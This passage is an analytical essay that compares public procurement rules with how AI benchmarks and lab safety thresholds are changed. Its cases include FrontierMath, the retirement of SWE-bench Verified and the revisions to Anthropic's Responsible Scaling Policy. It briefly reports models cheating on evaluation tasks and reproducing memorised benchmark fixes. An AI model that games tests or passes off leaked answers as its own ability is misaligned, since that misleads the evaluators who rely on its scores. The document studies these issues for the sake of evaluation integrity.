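Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored just over 25% when the company announced it, while earlier models had scored under 2%. Epoch later tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released and got about 10%, according to BusinessGhana. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, because the version announced in December used more computing power, the two organisations used different software and different sets of problems, and OpenAI's own results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch's.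 But because the 50-problem set was unfinished, outsiders had no quick way to rule out such training.

When a supplier has helped prepare a tender, the 2014 procurement directive requires the buyer to give the other bidders the relevant information that supplier received. The buyer may exclude the supplier only if nothing else would restore equal treatment. A benchmark can't equalize access this way, because giving every laboratory the FrontierMath solutions would ruin the test. Equal treatment has to mean that no laboratory gets them. The 50-problem set comes close to this, although OpenAI still receives the questions and could have its own mathematicians solve them.

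Epoch now discloses the funding and OpenAI's exclusive access on the benchmark's page. Disclosure helps readers discount a result, but they can't determine from it how much to discount.

### When discretion pays

Fixed rules also exclude useful information. An official may know that the cheapest builder always finishes late, but a formula written in advance may not let the official take that into account. Economists have tested whether officials use discretion well by studying contracts near a legal value limit, below which buyers have more freedom to choose whom to invite. Contracts just above and just below the limit should otherwise be much alike, so a sudden difference in outcomes there suggests that discretion had an effect.

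Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo (2018) applied this design to Italian public works in *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance*. Buyers with more discretion gave contracts to the same firms more often, and the measured outcomes were no worse and may have been better. The repeat awards could reflect favouritism, but the pattern also fits buyers rehiring firms that had done good work.

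Discretion had worse results in Hungary. Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, studied a reform that allowed a high-discretion procedure below a certain contract value. Buyers responded by setting contract values just under the limit to avoid auctions. Simply comparing contracts above and below the limit would therefore be misleading, because many of those below it were put there deliberately. Szucs combined the reform with a model of how buyers choose a procedure, and found that discretion raised prices, led to less productive contractors, and benefited firms with connections. Because the winners were less productive, the higher prices are less likely to reflect better quality.

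*Discretion and political favoritism* (Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus, 2025) examined changes to similar limits in the Czech Republic in 2012 and 2016 and also found contracts concentrated around the limits. This bunching is a useful warning sign because it shows that buyers manipulate contract sizes to gain discretion, though some may only want to avoid paperwork.

Whether discretion helps depends on what the official knows and wants. According to Stockholm University's *Ferenc Szucs in Journal of the European Economic Association*, discretion lets officials use their expertise but invites political favouritism if their incentives are misaligned. The Italian and Hungarian results are compatible if the two groups of buyers differed in these respects, though neither study tests that explanation against the other country's data. Both studies concern the freedom to choose who competes, not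 the freedom to change the scoring once bids are in.

AI evaluators often have the expertise to use discretion well, since someone who reads a model's logs can spot a broken task or a way of cheating that the plan didn't cover. Their incentives are more doubtful when the developer pays them or controls their access. Discretion is therefore safest when outsiders can see how it changed the results, as when METR published GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon under three different treatments of cheating.

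### Amend, or cancel

A public buyer who discovers a mistake before the deadline can amend the tender documents. If the change is significant, the 2014 directive requires the buyer to extend the deadline in proportion to the change's importance. Every supplier sees the new rule and can revise its bid.

After opening the bids, the buyer can no longer rewrite the criteria. The narrow exception in *TNS Dimarso* covers only the evaluation method. The buyer can, however, cancel the tender and start a new one. In *EVN and Wienstrom* (2003), a dispute over an Austrian electricity contract, the European Court of Justice held that a buyer must cancel the tender if a review body annuls one of the award criteria. The buyer can't delete the annulled criterion and add up the remaining points, because it would then be choosing the winner by different criteria from those it announced.

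Cancellation is expensive, and a buyer can abuse it to get rid of an unwelcome winner. But all the suppliers know it happened, and the favourite has to compete again.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks it had helped select in 2024, and urged other developers to stop too. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review in which at least six engineers independently examined each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs.

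| Finding | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests insist on details that the task doesn't specify | 35.5% |
| Tests check for functions that the task doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% |
| Total | 59.4% |

In one task, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the instructions, so a model could repair the program correctly and still fail.

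The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full set. If those 82 can't be solved without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%, so the leading models had little room left to improve. Some models did have inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them mentioned a detail from the program's later release notes. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to see what they remembered. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks.

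Like METR's review of failed attempts, the audit covered only tasks that a model had trouble with, so it wouldn't reveal tests that let bad repairs pass. OpenAI also competes on this benchmark, and a developer might abandon a benchmark because its rivals are winning. The published faults make that explanation less persuasive, since anyone can check them against the tasks.

OpenAI's decision resembles a cancelled tender. It left the old scores alone and told developers to move to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer signs of memorisation. But it had not yet audited the new benchmark's tests in the same way. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the later audit. Reviewers working with AI agents judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the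 tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

By then the best pass rate on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so at least 10 percentage points of an 80.3% score must come from broken tasks. Some of these had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. A buyer who cancels a tender because of a bad formula should test the next formula before announcing it, and anyone replacing a benchmark should do the same with the new one.

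### A laboratory moves its own threshold

A change to a safety threshold is harder to judge, because the company that changes the threshold is also bound by it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework from 2023, set out dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. It implied that the company would pause development if it couldn't put those safeguards in place.

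One threshold, called AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, in a notice on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. The company added that ruling out a crossing with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy.

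According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the new threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, which Anthropic had previously used as the threshold for the next level up. The company also dropped its implied commitment to pause and its promise to make a formal case that it had reduced the risks of automated research to an acceptable level. In return, it introduced regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, and kept all its existing safeguards.

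In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons for the change: its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. The policy adds that if a careful company paused alone, less careful ones could take the lead. Williams and Freund report another argument, that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed because doing so would have expensive consequences.

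In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Anthropic was giving up on hard commitments and had changed requirements "somewhat when inconvenient". Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse. They still came to see the change more favourably, partly because the old policy already had an escape clause and partly because they prefer an honest weak commitment to a strong one that nobody will keep.

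That preference is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the timing was right. Anthropic formally followed the right order by changing the threshold before it had found any model above it, but it knew that its latest model was getting close. Similarly, a buyer who knows roughly what the suppliers will charge and changes the price formula a day before the deadline has technically followed the rule. METR, an outside reviewer, also concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February report didn't adequately support its claim that this risk was very low.

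Anthropic revised the threshold twice more. In April it clarified that AI progress has to double, rather than researchers' productivity. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the threshold isn't met if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might continue without speeding up, and the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration.

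*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from figures in Anthropic's unredacted August risk report, just below the threshold of 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

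A company that kept rewriting its threshold only to avoid reaching it would probably not have made that announcement. But the announcement committed Anthropic to less than it would have under the earlier policy. Meeting the threshold now commits Anthropic to security research, comprehensive logging of its AI development, alignment tests and public reports. Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead over its competitors.

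### A rule for changing the rules

Procurement allows a change when everyone affected can still respond to it, and otherwise requires a fresh start. A benchmark never closes, so each change divides its results into those the evaluator has already seen and those still to come. For future results, it is enough to announce the new rule before testing begins. For past results, the evaluator already knows whom a correction would help, and needs to give outsiders a way to check it. A legitimate change therefore meets five conditions:

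- The evaluator announces it before obtaining the results it will affect.
- The new version has a number and a date, and the old one stays available.
- The evaluator publishes its reasons and the evidence for them.
- Old and new scores appear side by side.
- The evaluator rescores earlier entrants under the new version.

Epoch's correction of FrontierMath comes close to this. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* saying that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised new scores after a human review. It released the corrected version on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, 42% of the original 350 in total, and kept the old version online. It then rescored a selection of notable models. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors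 in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board but rankings stayed broadly similar.

The work needed for rescoring depends on what was wrong:

| What changed | What to do with earlier models |
|---|---|
| Answer key or grading code | Grade the saved answers again |
| Wording of a question | Run the models again on that question |
| Time, tools or computing budget | Run the models again on the whole test |
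| Weights or aggregation rule | Recalculate from the saved task scores |
| Pass mark or safety threshold | Judge the old results against both versions |

The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records examples of the first two cases from January 2026. The grader had wrongly rejected answers to one problem, so Epoch regraded the saved answers, and five model versions gained a point. Another problem was misstated, and Epoch reran it only for models that had scored above 10%. That saved money but gave weaker models no chance to gain the point, worth about two percentage points on a 48-problem test. When a developer has withdrawn an old model, nobody can rerun it, so its score should stay with the old version of the benchmark, and readers shouldn't compare it with scores from newer versions.

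Rescoring every model can still favor one of them if the evaluator searches for faults selectively. Suppose a test marks correct answers as incorrect on nine questions. Models A and B each lose six points this way, three of them on the same questions. An evaluator who reviews only A's failures will find six of the nine faults. Correcting them gives A six points and B three, although every correction is right and applies to both models. The evaluator should therefore review every item, or a random sample, without knowing which models passed it.

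Anthropic's policy meets some of the five conditions. The company dates and numbers each version, gives reasons, and publishes marked-up comparisons for most of its recent revisions. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also preserves the original wording of safety goals that the company has completed or changed. The policy is weakest on advance notice, because it lets Anthropic publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

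A laboratory that finds its safety threshold too lax should be able to tighten it at once, because waiting would expose other people to the danger. A looser threshold should apply only to models whose testing begins after a notice period, and the laboratory should keep reporting for a while whether each new model would have crossed the old one. If this had been the practice in February 2026, Anthropic would have had to judge Claude Opus 4.6's immediate successors against AI R&D-4 as well, and readers could have seen how much difference the new definition made.
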